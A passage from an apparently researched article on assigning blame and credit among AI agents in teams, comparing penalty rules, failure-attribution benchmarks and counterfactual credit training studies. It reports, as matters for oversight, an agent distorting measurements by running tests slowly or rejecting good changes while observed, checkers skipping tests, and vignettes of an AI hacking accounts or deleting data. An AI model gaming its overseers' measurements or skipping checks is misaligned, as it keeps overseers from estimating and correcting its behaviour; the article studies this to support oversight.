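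The researchers hold the AI and the designers of the flagging system responsible for all 156 unflagged errors, including the 83 that review wouldn't have fixed. They argue that the AI should always consider whether a person might help. That standard is fair for judging a decision made under uncertainty, but it is a poor basis for setting the size of a penalty. If the penalty for each error equalled the harm, flagging these cases would spare the AI 156 penalties but prevent only 73 errors. Flagging would seem about twice as useful as it was, so the AI would learn to flag too many cases.

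Qi and colleagues include a discount for cost in their general definition but don't specify its form, and the X-ray study doesn't assign a cost to the doctor's time. Without that figure, an overseer can't tell how many of the 73 errors were worth preventing.

### RECON: comparing robots with the least harm they could have done

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents RECON, a training method built around preventability. RECON is for robots whose work has side effects when they operate in the same place. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor at once will block people who need to get through.

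For each robot, RECON compares the team's current penalty with the lowest penalty the team could have had if only that robot had changed its plan. The larger the gap, the more blame the robot gets. RECON uses these blame scores to divide the team's penalty among the robots, which then plan again, putting their task first and avoiding side effects second.

Dividing the whole penalty matters because each robot's gap can be small in a crowd. In the experiments, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. In a simple version, the penalty for N robots in a corridor is log(N + 1), which is 2.40 for ten robots and 2.30 for nine. Each of the ten could have reduced the penalty by only about 0.1 by staying away. The ten gaps add up to less than half of the total, so penalizing robots only for their own gaps would leave most of the penalty unassigned.

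The researchers simulated underwater robots carrying chemical samples near coral, kitchen robots carrying food past garbage bins, and warehouse robots. They ranked the robots by blame and retrained only the highest-ranked. With half of the robots retrained, RECON consistently had lower side-effect penalties than the alternatives in all three settings and with different team sizes. It took somewhat longer to run, needing about 205 minutes with 100 kitchen robots, compared with 174 for a method based on the difference reward.

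They also ran a test with two physical robots, on a map where avoiding every side effect was impossible.

| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Robots that ignored side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference reward, as modified for the experiment | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward, which combines a robot's own task with a share of the team's penalty | 46.83% |
| RECON | 10.33% |

The standard deviations were about 5 to 7 percentage points, so RECON's advantage is large. The modified difference reward did not clearly improve on ignoring side effects.

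The test can't show that the avoider rule is better than the causer rule. The modified difference reward replaces the usual baseline, such as an agent's absence, with the highest penalty the robot could have produced, and considers only the features that produce side effects. It therefore measures how much worse the robot could have done, which isn't how the causer rule would normally measure contribution.

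The choice between the lowest and the highest penalty may not explain the result. Neither depends much on what the robot did, so if each score were used as a reward, both should change the robot's behavior in roughly the same way. The choice matters more when the scores determine how to divide a penalty or which robots to retrain. The version of RECON in the physical test also had another advantage, because it used a learned model to extend the penalties to situations it hadn't seen, and its training data included alternative situations as well as those that occurred.

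Finally, the robots that caused the side effects were also the ones that could prevent them. A clean test would need a case like Case A, where one agent starts the harm and another can stop it at lower cost, and would need to change only the rule. RECON's results are still encouraging for an overseer because they show that penalties based on what each agent could have improved can work in training.

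### CARGO: avoidable risk on a motorway

CARGO, the method for merging cars that separates contribution from responsibility, comes closer to testing what preventability adds. Teng and colleagues estimate responsibility by predicting the consequences of five actions: moving one lane left, moving one lane right, speeding up, slowing down and holding speed. For each action, a model generates eight possible short futures for every affected car. The risk score averages the worst two, so rare but serious outcomes count heavily.

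The method then compares the risk of what a car did with the average risk under a safer reference policy. To build this reference, it takes the car's current probability of choosing each action and lowers it according to the action's risk:

reference probability of an action ∝ current probability × exp(−β × risk)

A larger β gives a safer reference, and the experiments set β to 1. The method counts only increases in risk for each affected car, so the protection an action gives one car doesn't offset the danger it creates for another.

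Keeping the reference close to current behaviour makes an agent that rarely takes care appear less responsible for being careless. Suppose that skipping tests gives a checker a risk score of 2 and running them gives 0. The checker's responsibility for skipping them is about 1.76 if it usually tests half the time, 0.90 if it tests one time in ten, and 0.14 if it tests one time in a hundred. COMA's learned baseline has a similar weakness.

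CARGO first trains the cars for reward and accepts the result if their predicted risk is low enough. Otherwise, it requires larger risk reductions from cars with more responsibility. It caps each required reduction at half of the largest reduction it estimates the car could make in one limited training update, so a car with no safer option has a cap of zero. If the cars can't meet all the requirements together, CARGO scales the requirements down and, if necessary, drops them.

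In dense traffic, all the merging cars joined the motorway without a crash in 31.00% of test runs, compared with 18.67% for the best competing method. Crashes occurred in 4.67% of runs, compared with 10.67% for the competing method with the fewest crashes. Most of the remaining runs ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge, so the system is still far from ready for use on roads. The gains were smaller in light traffic, where the success rate was 88.00%, compared with 83.33%, and crashes occurred in 2.00% of runs, compared with 2.33%.

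The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version, in dense traffic | Successful runs | Runs with a crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARGO | 31.00% | 4.67% | 21.97 m/s |
| Every car gets equal responsibility | 13.00% | 6.67% | 13.90 m/s |
| No responsibility and no preventive correction | 11.00% | 14.33% | 17.44 m/s |
| No reward for contribution | 2.33% | 19.33% | 20.49 m/s |

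The first two rows show the effect of estimating responsibility, because both versions correct the cars for safety and differ only in how they divide the correction. Correcting every car equally prevented most of the crashes that occurred without correction, but made traffic very slow. Directing the correction at the cars with avoidable risk restored the speed and more than doubled the success rate. The crash rate also fell from 6.67% to 4.67%, but this difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

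The pattern was even clearer in light traffic. With equal responsibility, 59.33% of runs succeeded, compared with 86.00% with no preventive correction. Crash rates were similar, at 7.00% and 7.67%. Equal responsibility here resembles making both agents take care in Case A, where the extra care costs more than it saves.

These experiments support directing safety corrections at the agents with avoidable risk rather than spreading them evenly. They don't test whether avoidable risk is a better guide for those corrections than causal contribution, because CARGO uses contribution to reward helpful behaviour instead. Removing that reward lowered the success rate in dense traffic more than equalizing responsibility did, so an overseer who measures only preventability may miss something that contribution captures.

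### The price each method puts on prevention

RECON and CARGO make assumptions about the full cost of a precaution rather than estimating it. RECON puts the task first, so it treats any precaution that reduces task performance as too costly and any that leaves performance unchanged as costless. In Case A, the lowest total cost is 3, but this rule doesn't achieve it. If the task reward includes the costs of rehearsing and testing, neither agent takes care and the total cost is 10. If the reward leaves them out, both agents take care and the total cost is 7.4.

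This ordering is reasonable when the task is very valuable and the side effects are minor, such as a robot briefly blocking a corridor. It is much less reasonable when the side effect is the deletion of a production database.

CARGO measures the burden of a correction by how far it departs from current behaviour. When it has to correct the cars, it looks for the policy closest to the one it trained for reward. This keeps some of the value of speed and timely merging, but a small change in an agent's behaviour can still be burdensome, and a large one can take almost no effort. A checker that has never run its tests would have to change its behaviour a lot to start, even if each test took a fraction of a second.

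### Calculating the net saving directly

An overseer that can estimate costs doesn't need either shortcut. For each agent, it can calculate

net saving = (chance of harm without the precaution − chance with it) × harm − cost of the precaution

In Case A, the net saving is (10% − 2%) × 100 − 1 = 7 for the checker and (10% − 2%) × 100 − 6 = 2 for the worker, so the checker is the cheapest avoider. The overseer should then repeat the calculation for the worker, assuming that the checker tests. The worker's net saving falls to −4.4, so the worker should do nothing.

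In Case B, each agent starts with a net saving of 7, and once either takes care, the other still has a net saving of 0.6, so both should act. Repeating the calculation this way finds every agent that should act, but it can fail when precautions work only in combination, as when two workers would both have to fix their changes. The overseer should therefore also test pairs of agents whenever a serious harm occurs and no single agent has a positive net saving.

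The ranking in Case A holds even if the estimates are fairly far off. If the other figures are right, the checker remains the cheapest avoider as long as its tests cost less than 6 units, six times the original estimate. The same is true if the tests catch fewer bad changes than the assumed 80%, as long as they catch more than 30%. An overseer should make the same check for its own team, because a ranking that a small error would reverse gives little reason to single out one agent.

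### Estimating the cost of a precaution

Computing is usually the easiest cost to measure. The overseer can record how much processor time and how many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) a precaution uses, and multiply them by their prices. But the average price can differ from what a particular precaution actually costs. A rehearsal on a copy of the database costs little extra if the team already keeps that copy for other purposes, while the checker's tests cost more than the average price if they compete with urgent work for the same processors. Costs can also vary between tasks, so an average would hide the tasks on which testing is too expensive.

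Delay is harder to value because some minutes matter more than others. Ten minutes of testing matters little if the change has to wait for another part of the project anyway, but if five other changes are waiting for the same checker, it delays all six. The overseer therefore needs to measure how much later the whole job finishes, since the length of the test alone could greatly overstate or understate the delay.

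The overseer can measure the task reward lost to a precaution by running the same tasks with and without it. It should choose at random which tasks get the precaution, because an agent left to choose may take it mainly on difficult tasks, which would make the precaution seem to cause the lower performance. An agent with little practice may also perform the precaution slowly or badly at first, so an early measurement can overstate the reward that would be lost after training.

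If the team's reward already includes both the harm and the costs, the difference between the two sets of runs is the net saving, and subtracting the cost again would count it twice. Measuring the saving this way is simple but can take many runs. If harm of 100 units occurs on 10% of tasks without tests and 2% with them, it takes roughly 90 tasks with tests and 90 without before the checker's saving of 7 is two standard errors above zero. The worker's saving of 2 would take about 1,100 of each. For rarer harms, the overseer would probably have to estimate the probabilities separately, for example by planting errors and counting how many the precaution catches.

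False alarms are probably the easiest cost to overlook, and they can change which agent is the cheapest avoider. Suppose that nine in ten changes are good, that running the checker's tests uses 0.1 units of computing, and that wrongly rejecting a good change costs 20. If the tests reject 5% of good changes, false alarms cost an average of 0.9 per change, and the checker's precaution costs 1 in total, as in Case A. If the tests reject a third of good changes, the total rises to 6.1, and the worker becomes the cheapest avoider.

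The false-alarm rate is hard to learn from ordinary records because a rejected change never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The overseer can try a random sample of the rejected changes on a copy of the database, or ask a person to review them. But the sample may miss good changes that the worker stopped proposing because it expected the checker to reject them.

Each of these estimates is also less reliable if the agent can influence it. If a checker runs its tests slowly or rejects good changes while the overseer is measuring it, preventing harm will look more burdensome for that checker than it is. Where possible, the overseer should measure the burden by running the tests itself.

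## Finding the responsible agent in the record of a failure

After a failure, an overseer often has only a log to work from, because rerunning the system takes a lot of compute or nobody saved the earlier state of the database. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". Most methods ask a language model to identify both from the log, and researchers score its answer against human annotators' labels. Those labels depend on a definition of responsibility that already favours one of the two penalty rules.

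### Two definitions of the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted to fit. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they label the earliest one.

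Suppose neither agent took care in Case A and a bad change got through. Correcting either the worker's change or the checker's approval would have saved the database. Both mistakes are decisive, but the worker is labeled responsible because its mistake came first. This result matches the causer rule, and it depends only on the order of events.

The instructions to annotators don't quite match this definition. Annotators first had to identify the agent that made "the most serious mistake", and then the step. An annotator who thought skipping tests was worse than writing a bad change could choose the checker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective, and their three annotators were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

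In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable for their benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent's explicit job is to catch the mistake, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier fails to notice, so the verifier gets the label. By the same reasoning, the checker gets the label in Case A.

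The avoider rule also selects the checker in Case A, but TraceElephant's definition doesn't depend on cost. It is closer to the doctrine of last clear chance, and it would still select the checker if testing cost 6 and rehearsal cost 1. The table shows the total cost if an overseer imposed a penalty of 100 on the labelled agent after every harm.

| Definition behind the label | Case A | Case A with the costs swapped | Case B |
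|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest decisive mistake | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| TraceElephant: missed chance to recover | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Neither definition achieves the best result of 2.4 in Case B, because each label names only one agent.

TraceElephant's formal definition is also broader than its description. It treats failure as inevitable only when every feasible continuation of the run fails, and it doesn't mention roles. An overseer who applied it literally could blame an agent that only scheduled the change, if that agent could have stopped it. Before the run begins, the overseer should therefore write down who is responsible for checking what.

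Both benchmarks attribute every failure to an agent. Who&When's instructions tell annotators to pick one even if no agent made an obvious mistake. But in Case A, 2% of tasks end in harm even when the checker runs its tests properly. Annotators using TraceElephant's definition would presumably still blame the checker, because it was expected to catch the error and didn't. Penalties based on such labels would make the checker strictly liable. A negligence rule would require letting annotators answer that no agent omitted a worthwhile precaution.

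Several later methods keep the earliest-error label. *DCFA* (2026) defends it as the most actionable point for repair, but in Case A the earliest point is the harder one to fix. *ReCast* (2026) notes that the label doesn't mean the other steps were free of errors. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, observes that labels could cover several agents when causes interact, as Case B requires.

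### How often current methods find the right agent

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems. Two are teams of agents, and the third is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Each record includes every agent's inputs and outputs and comes with a copy of the system that can be rerun.

Three annotators labelled the failures. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark therefore has a single correct answer for some questions on which experienced people initially disagreed.

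The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it the correct answer to the task or the test results.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record except agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and partial reruns | 67% | 33% |

Without the correct answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59% on the agent and 26% on the step.

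Recording inputs is especially important for the avoider rule, because the rule depends on what an agent knew. A log of outputs can show that the worker wrote a warning, but not that the checker received it. Who&When records only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures.

The partial reruns test up to three suspected mistakes. Each rerun replays the run up to the suspected step, steers the agent away from the mistake and checks its behaviour over the next three steps. It doesn't finish the task, so it can show that the agent's behaviour improved but not that the improvement would have prevented the failure.

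Attribution can also be less accurate for early mistakes. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the method located 52% of the decisive mistakes in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* that when a web search fails, existing tools often blame the agent that reports finding nothing, although an earlier agent may have written too narrow a query. A tool biased toward blaming later agents would tend to miss the worker's mistakes and blame the checker.

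Later methods are much better at finding the step. On Who&When, the best original method found it in 14.2% of failures, while Ma and colleagues reached up to 36.2% using Shapley values and simulated corrections. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested a newer method on 1,228 failures without giving it the correct answers. The method first estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent misread a correct source, accepted an unverified claim, passed on an existing error or repaired one. It makes a final judgment using these findings and the whole log.

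BLADE found the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five groups of failures, but the results differed widely between groups.

| Group of failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Planted errors, DyLAN | 59.2% | 56.6% |
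| Planted errors, MetaGPT | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The first two groups contain failures that occurred naturally, so they are probably a better guide to what an overseer can expect.

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. When Guo and colleagues simply gave the whole log to the model that BLADE uses, it averaged 60.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 52.0% in identifying the step. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Running BLADE on all 1,228 failures cost about $1.90, while the annotators of Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures.

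BLADE also collects evidence that its final answer leaves out. If the checker approved a change without testing it, BLADE would probably record that the checker had accepted an unverified claim. But the final answer follows Who&When's definition, so it should name the worker. An overseer applying the avoider rule could keep the finding about the checker and add estimates of how much effort each precaution would have taken.

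A method's accuracy at naming the responsible agent can overstate how well it works. With only a worker and a checker to choose from, a random guess would be right half the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can also name the right agent but choose the wrong step. If the overseer penalized a harmless message from the checker instead of its approval, training would discourage the wrong behaviour.

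### Labels that credit attempts at repair

Some training methods for a single model find the first error in its reasoning and mark every later step as invalid. In a team of agents, this would penalize a checker that ran its tests and raised a warning that the others ignored. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this.

One judge, which could be a language model or a set of automatic tests, checks whether the run is still on track at a given message in the log. A binary search finds the message where the verdict changes, which takes about ten checks for a log of 1,000 messages. A second judge credits later messages that help bring the run back on track. The model then trains on pairs that contrast the first harmful message with a better one for the same situation.

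The result depends on what "on track" means. The worker made the first error if the first judge considers the run off track as soon as the worker submits a bad change, but the checker made it if the judge considers the change recoverable until the checker approves it. The judge's instructions therefore determine which agent is held responsible, just as the two benchmark definitions do.

The binary search can also miss the first error. If a run goes wrong, recovers and fails again, the verdict changes more than once, and the search may find the later change. Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical framework and leave experiments for future work, so we don't yet know whether crediting repairs this way improves a team.

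### How people divide blame

How people assign blame affects the labels they write. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments, each with 50 to 160 participants from the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and deserved blame for it.

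When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the AI scored 80 as a cause and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the AI gave the order and the human carried it out, the human again scored higher, so proximity to the harm can't explain both results. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less autonomous than humans.

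Another experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 as a cause and the planner scored 69. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two scores didn't differ significantly. Annotators of agent teams may similarly tend to blame the agent that carried out the harmful act.

People also count omissions as causes. In one version, the AI's developer had skipped safety evaluations that could have revealed the problem, much as a checker might skip its tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that did the hacking.

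Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system deleted data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Participants said whether the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. They then divided the fault by percentage.

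Among parties that had unintentionally contributed to the harm, those with more of the duty and ability to prevent it usually received more fault. Their share was at least as large as the others' in 84% of comparisons, versus 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares. This pattern combines elements of both rules, since contributing makes a party eligible for fault and being more able and obliged to prevent the harm raises its share. But the questions didn't cover how much money or effort prevention would have required.

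The percentages were less reliable than the ranking. Two parties with the same answers on contribution, duty and ability received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% when shuffled. An overseer should therefore be cautious about turning annotators' percentages directly into penalties.

How people divide fault also depends on which parties they can blame. In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Increasing everyone else's share in proportion would explain much of this, but in 27% of those answers the victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase.

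Labels for agent teams could have the same problem. An annotator who can name only the agents in the log can't blame whoever wrote inadequate tests for the checker, and couldn't have named Railway after the PocketOS deletion.

### What attribution errors do to incentives

Some developers already use attribution in training. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, for example, penalize each role according to the share of its own steps that caused a failure. When penalties depend on attribution, mistakes change how much an agent gains by taking care:

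expected saving from care = accuracy × penalty × reduction in the chance of harm

Suppose attribution finds the intended agent 66% of the time and nobody is penalized when it fails. With a penalty of 100 in Case A, either precaution reduces the chance of harm by 8 percentage points, which lowers the intended agent's expected penalty by 0.66 × 100 × 0.08, or about 5.3 units. Under the causer rule, the worker doesn't rehearse because rehearsing costs 6, so the total cost is 10. Under the avoider rule, the checker tests because testing costs only 1, so the total cost is 3.

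The worker would rehearse only if attribution were more than 75% accurate, while the checker would test as long as it were more than 12.5% accurate. Penalizing the agent that can more easily take precautions can therefore work despite many more attribution errors.

The overseer can compensate for missed penalties by dividing the penalty by the accuracy. A penalty of 100 becomes about 152, which restores the expected saving to 8. Under the causer rule, the worker then rehearses, and the total cost falls from 10 to 8.

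This requires knowing the accuracy for each agent, since an overall average can mislead. If a tool catches 40% of the worker's mistakes and 92% of the checker's, its average may be 66%, but a penalty of 152 gives the worker an expected saving of only 4.8 from rehearsing, so it still won't rehearse.

Dividing by the accuracy is riskier when a failed attribution penalizes the wrong agent. Suppose the overseer means to penalize the worker but penalizes the checker instead 34% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the outcome is the same as in the earlier example where the overseer picked the checker only one time in three: the checker tests, the worker doesn't rehearse, and the total cost is 3. The mistakes happen to help here because the checker is the cheapest avoider.

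Raising the penalty to 152 can undo this. The checker may still test while the worker does nothing, but the reverse is now stable too. If the worker rehearses, testing would save the checker only 0.8, so the checker doesn't test and the total cost is 8.

The higher penalty also falls on careful agents. If a checker tests every change but the worker doesn't rehearse, harm still occurs on 2% of tasks, so the checker's expected penalty per task rises from 0.68 to 1.03. If it earns 1.8 for each change it handles and spends 1 on tests, it goes from gaining 0.12 per change to losing 0.23, and would do better to reject every change. In a larger team, oversight may also mistakenly penalize agents that could not have prevented the harm, and they can avoid those penalties only by taking on less work.

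Withholding a penalty is therefore safer when the attribution is doubtful. BLADE's model gives a probability for each possible step, so an overseer could act only when one step is much more probable than the others, or when two methods agree. This would turn some wrong penalties into missed ones, which a larger penalty can offset. The overseer could estimate how often it penalizes each agent correctly by planting errors in its own team's runs, though planted errors may be easier to trace than natural ones.

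## Training with individual penalties: what the experiments found

An overseer that can rerun a task can measure each agent's effect on the result without relying on a log. It can then train each agent on its own measured effect instead of on the team's result. Several studies in 2026 compared this method with a shared reward, and their outcomes range from a large gain to a small loss.

### A wildfire with eight agents

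The cleanest comparison comes from *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), for which Moghaddasi built a simulator called FLARE. A fire starts at a random place on a 64-by-64 grid, and eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) have up to 100 steps to contain it. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, which combine a movement with either a way of fighting the fire or no firefighting. The burn score averages how long each cell burned, up to a cap, so a lower score is better.

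FLARE can save a simulated fire at any moment and replay it from there. It calculates an agent's difference reward by replaying one step without that agent's firefighting, using the same random draws for how the fire spreads. The reward is how much more burns in the replay. Moghaddasi trained teams with this reward and three others.

| What each agent received in training | Burn score on new fires |
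|---|---|
| The team's result, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Credit estimated by a learned critic | 27.0% |
| A count of the cells it treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Its difference reward | 20.9% |

Each score averages the middle four of eight training runs, all tested on the same thirty fires. The difference reward beat the shared reward and the cell count in all eight matched pairs of runs. Its lead grew when Moghaddasi made ground crews carry their own water and let firelines start from burned ground. With those changes, the scores were 11.3% for the difference reward, 21.2% for the shared reward and 17.5% for the cell count.

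The cell count is flawed because it rewards both agents when two treat the same cell. The difference reward gives each of them zero, since removing either one changes nothing. The same zero lets two workers with equally bad changes escape blame, but in a fire it is useful because it encourages agents to spread out.

None of the eight agents in FLARE starts a fire, and firefighting can't make one worse, so all of them are in the checker's position. They are also rewarded at every step, not only after a disaster, which is the condition under which a difference reward can teach a checker to test. FLARE therefore supports measuring each agent's effect, but it gives no reason to single out whoever started the harm. It is also a single task, and its difference reward covers only one step, so a crew digging a fireline gets no credit at that step for stopping the fire twenty steps later.

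### Accurate predictions, wrong credit

The learned critic was meant to provide the same information without the replays. It follows COMA's design, scoring each action against the agent's average. Agents trained on the credit it assigned did no better than agents trained on a shared reward.

Moghaddasi examined four of these critics and found that their predictions explained 91 to 95% of the variation in the team's results. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the fire.

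The two findings are compatible because one agent's choice accounts for very little of the variation in results. Suppose results on database tasks have a standard deviation of 50 units, mostly because some tasks are harder than others. If a checker tests half the time and each test gains the team 7 units, testing explains about 0.5% of the variance. A critic that ignored testing could still explain more than 99% of the variance, but it would be useless for training the checker.

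Exaggerated credit might not matter by itself, since the training algorithm rescales credit in every batch. But the critics had more serious faults. They ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these have quite different abilities, and untrained critics did the same. The trained critics also gave credit in many cases where all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay. Half of the agents trained on this credit got stuck on extreme action scores and stopped learning, but preventing that didn't help.

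Replays add noise of their own, which FLARE mostly avoids by reusing the random draws. When Moghaddasi used separate random draws for the two versions of a step, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger, and 47% of the values were negative, even though firefighting can't increase burning. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for a single language model that searches for answers. The credit given to a decision had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time with independent replays and 6.9% of the time with replays that shared the original run's random draws.

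### Removing one agent from a language-model team

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests an absence baseline on pairs of language models solving mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone, and rewards the Thinker with the team's result minus the Solver's solo result. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward blends the team's result with its solo result.

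The table shows how much CCPO changed accuracy compared with a shared reward, in percentage points.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +1.0 | +15.0 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 | +10.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.2 | −12.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.4 | +10.0 | −1.3 |

All four models improved on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training problems. But each figure comes from a single training run, and 2.2 points on MATH500 is 11 of its 500 problems. The AMC23 figures look dramatic mainly because that test has only 40 questions. A fifth model, OLMo 3 7B, trained with a different algorithm, scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with CCPO than with a shared reward. CCPO also used more computation because of the extra Solver runs.

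There is a theoretical reason to expect small gains. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Any benefit must come from reducing noise or from how they rescale the reward afterwards. But their main training algorithm already compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, which removes most of the effect of the problem's difficulty. Subtracting the result of a separate Solver run then adds that run's random variation. If the team and the Solver alone each succeed half the time on some problem, the subtraction doubles the variance of the Thinker's score.

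The Thinker also had little influence to measure. When the researchers removed it from three of the trained teams, accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. A shared reward credits such a Thinker whenever the Solver succeeds. Li and colleagues designed CCPO partly to discourage the free-riding that results.

### Replaying alternatives from the same point

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), keeps every agent in place and varies one agent's message. It goes back to the point where the agent wrote the message, has the agent write alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. COMA makes the same comparison but uses a critic's predictions instead of running the alternatives.

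The researchers trained a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. They compared C3 with a learned critic and with a method that gives every message in a run the same score.

| Benchmark | Learned critic | One shared score | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| CMATH | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

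The gain of 8.3 points on MATH500 is much larger than CCPO's and holds over five training runs. But messages in this experiment were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the same model scored 88.5% before any training, so the agents may have partly learned to be brief under the tighter limit. After training with the longer limit, C3 reached 89.5% and the learned critic 88.9%. The shared-score method reached 89.0% partway through training and then collapsed to 1.9%. That comparison used only one trained model per method.

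C3 also arranges its runs differently, trying two plans for each problem and continuing each one four ways, while the other methods start eight separate runs. This saves tokens, but it means the methods differ in more than how they assign credit.

As in FLARE, a critic was a poor substitute for replays. On new decisions, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh replays of each, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs.

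The method becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the replays into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its choice of words hardly affects the answer, and the differences between replays are almost entirely noise. An overseer would need many more replays to train such an agent individually, and might reasonably decide not to.

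### When individual credit did worse

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) reports the opposite result. In its system for writing chest X-ray reports, three agents describe the left, right and central regions, and a fourth combines their findings. All four began as copies of the same medical model, but each was trained with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

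With a shared reward, every agent received the final report's score. In the other setup, the researchers removed one regional agent's text, had the fourth agent write the report again, and rewarded the regional agent with the difference in score. The fourth agent kept the shared reward.

| Measure of clinical accuracy | Shared reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph | 0.316 | 0.292 |
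| CheXbert | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 |

The individual reward also did worse on all three measures on a second set of X-rays. The gaps are small and have no error ranges, but they are all in the same direction.

Baba and colleagues attribute the problem to the altered run. The fourth agent always receives three regional descriptions in normal use, so removing one gives it an input it never trained on. The difference therefore reflects both the value of the missing description and how well the agent handles its absence. Similarly, a checker that always receives the worker's notes might reject every change that arrives without them. The notes would then look essential, even if a checker that had learned to work without them would do just as well.

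The C3 study supports part of this explanation. In a three-agent team solving mathematics problems, deleting the first agent's message raised or lowered the average result by about 0.16, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. More reruns don't remove this shift, but Chen, Sun and colleagues show that the shift is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point. A training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same X-ray should therefore cancel much of it, so the extra randomness in the rewritten reports may have done as much damage as the unfamiliar input.

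For an overseer, these studies favour C3's approach of replacing an action with another that the same agent could plausibly have taken, because the other agents then face situations like those they are used to. The overseer must still restore the situation exactly, which is easiest when everything the agents read is text in the log.

### One model in several roles

Accident law deals with separate people, and fining a cyclist doesn't make a driver more careful. Agents in a team can be less separate because they may share a model. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such teams, lets a developer run all the roles on one model, share a model within groups of roles, or give each role its own. Separate models allow more specialization but need more memory and computing. The eight FLARE agents share one network, and C3's Reasoner and Actor also share one.

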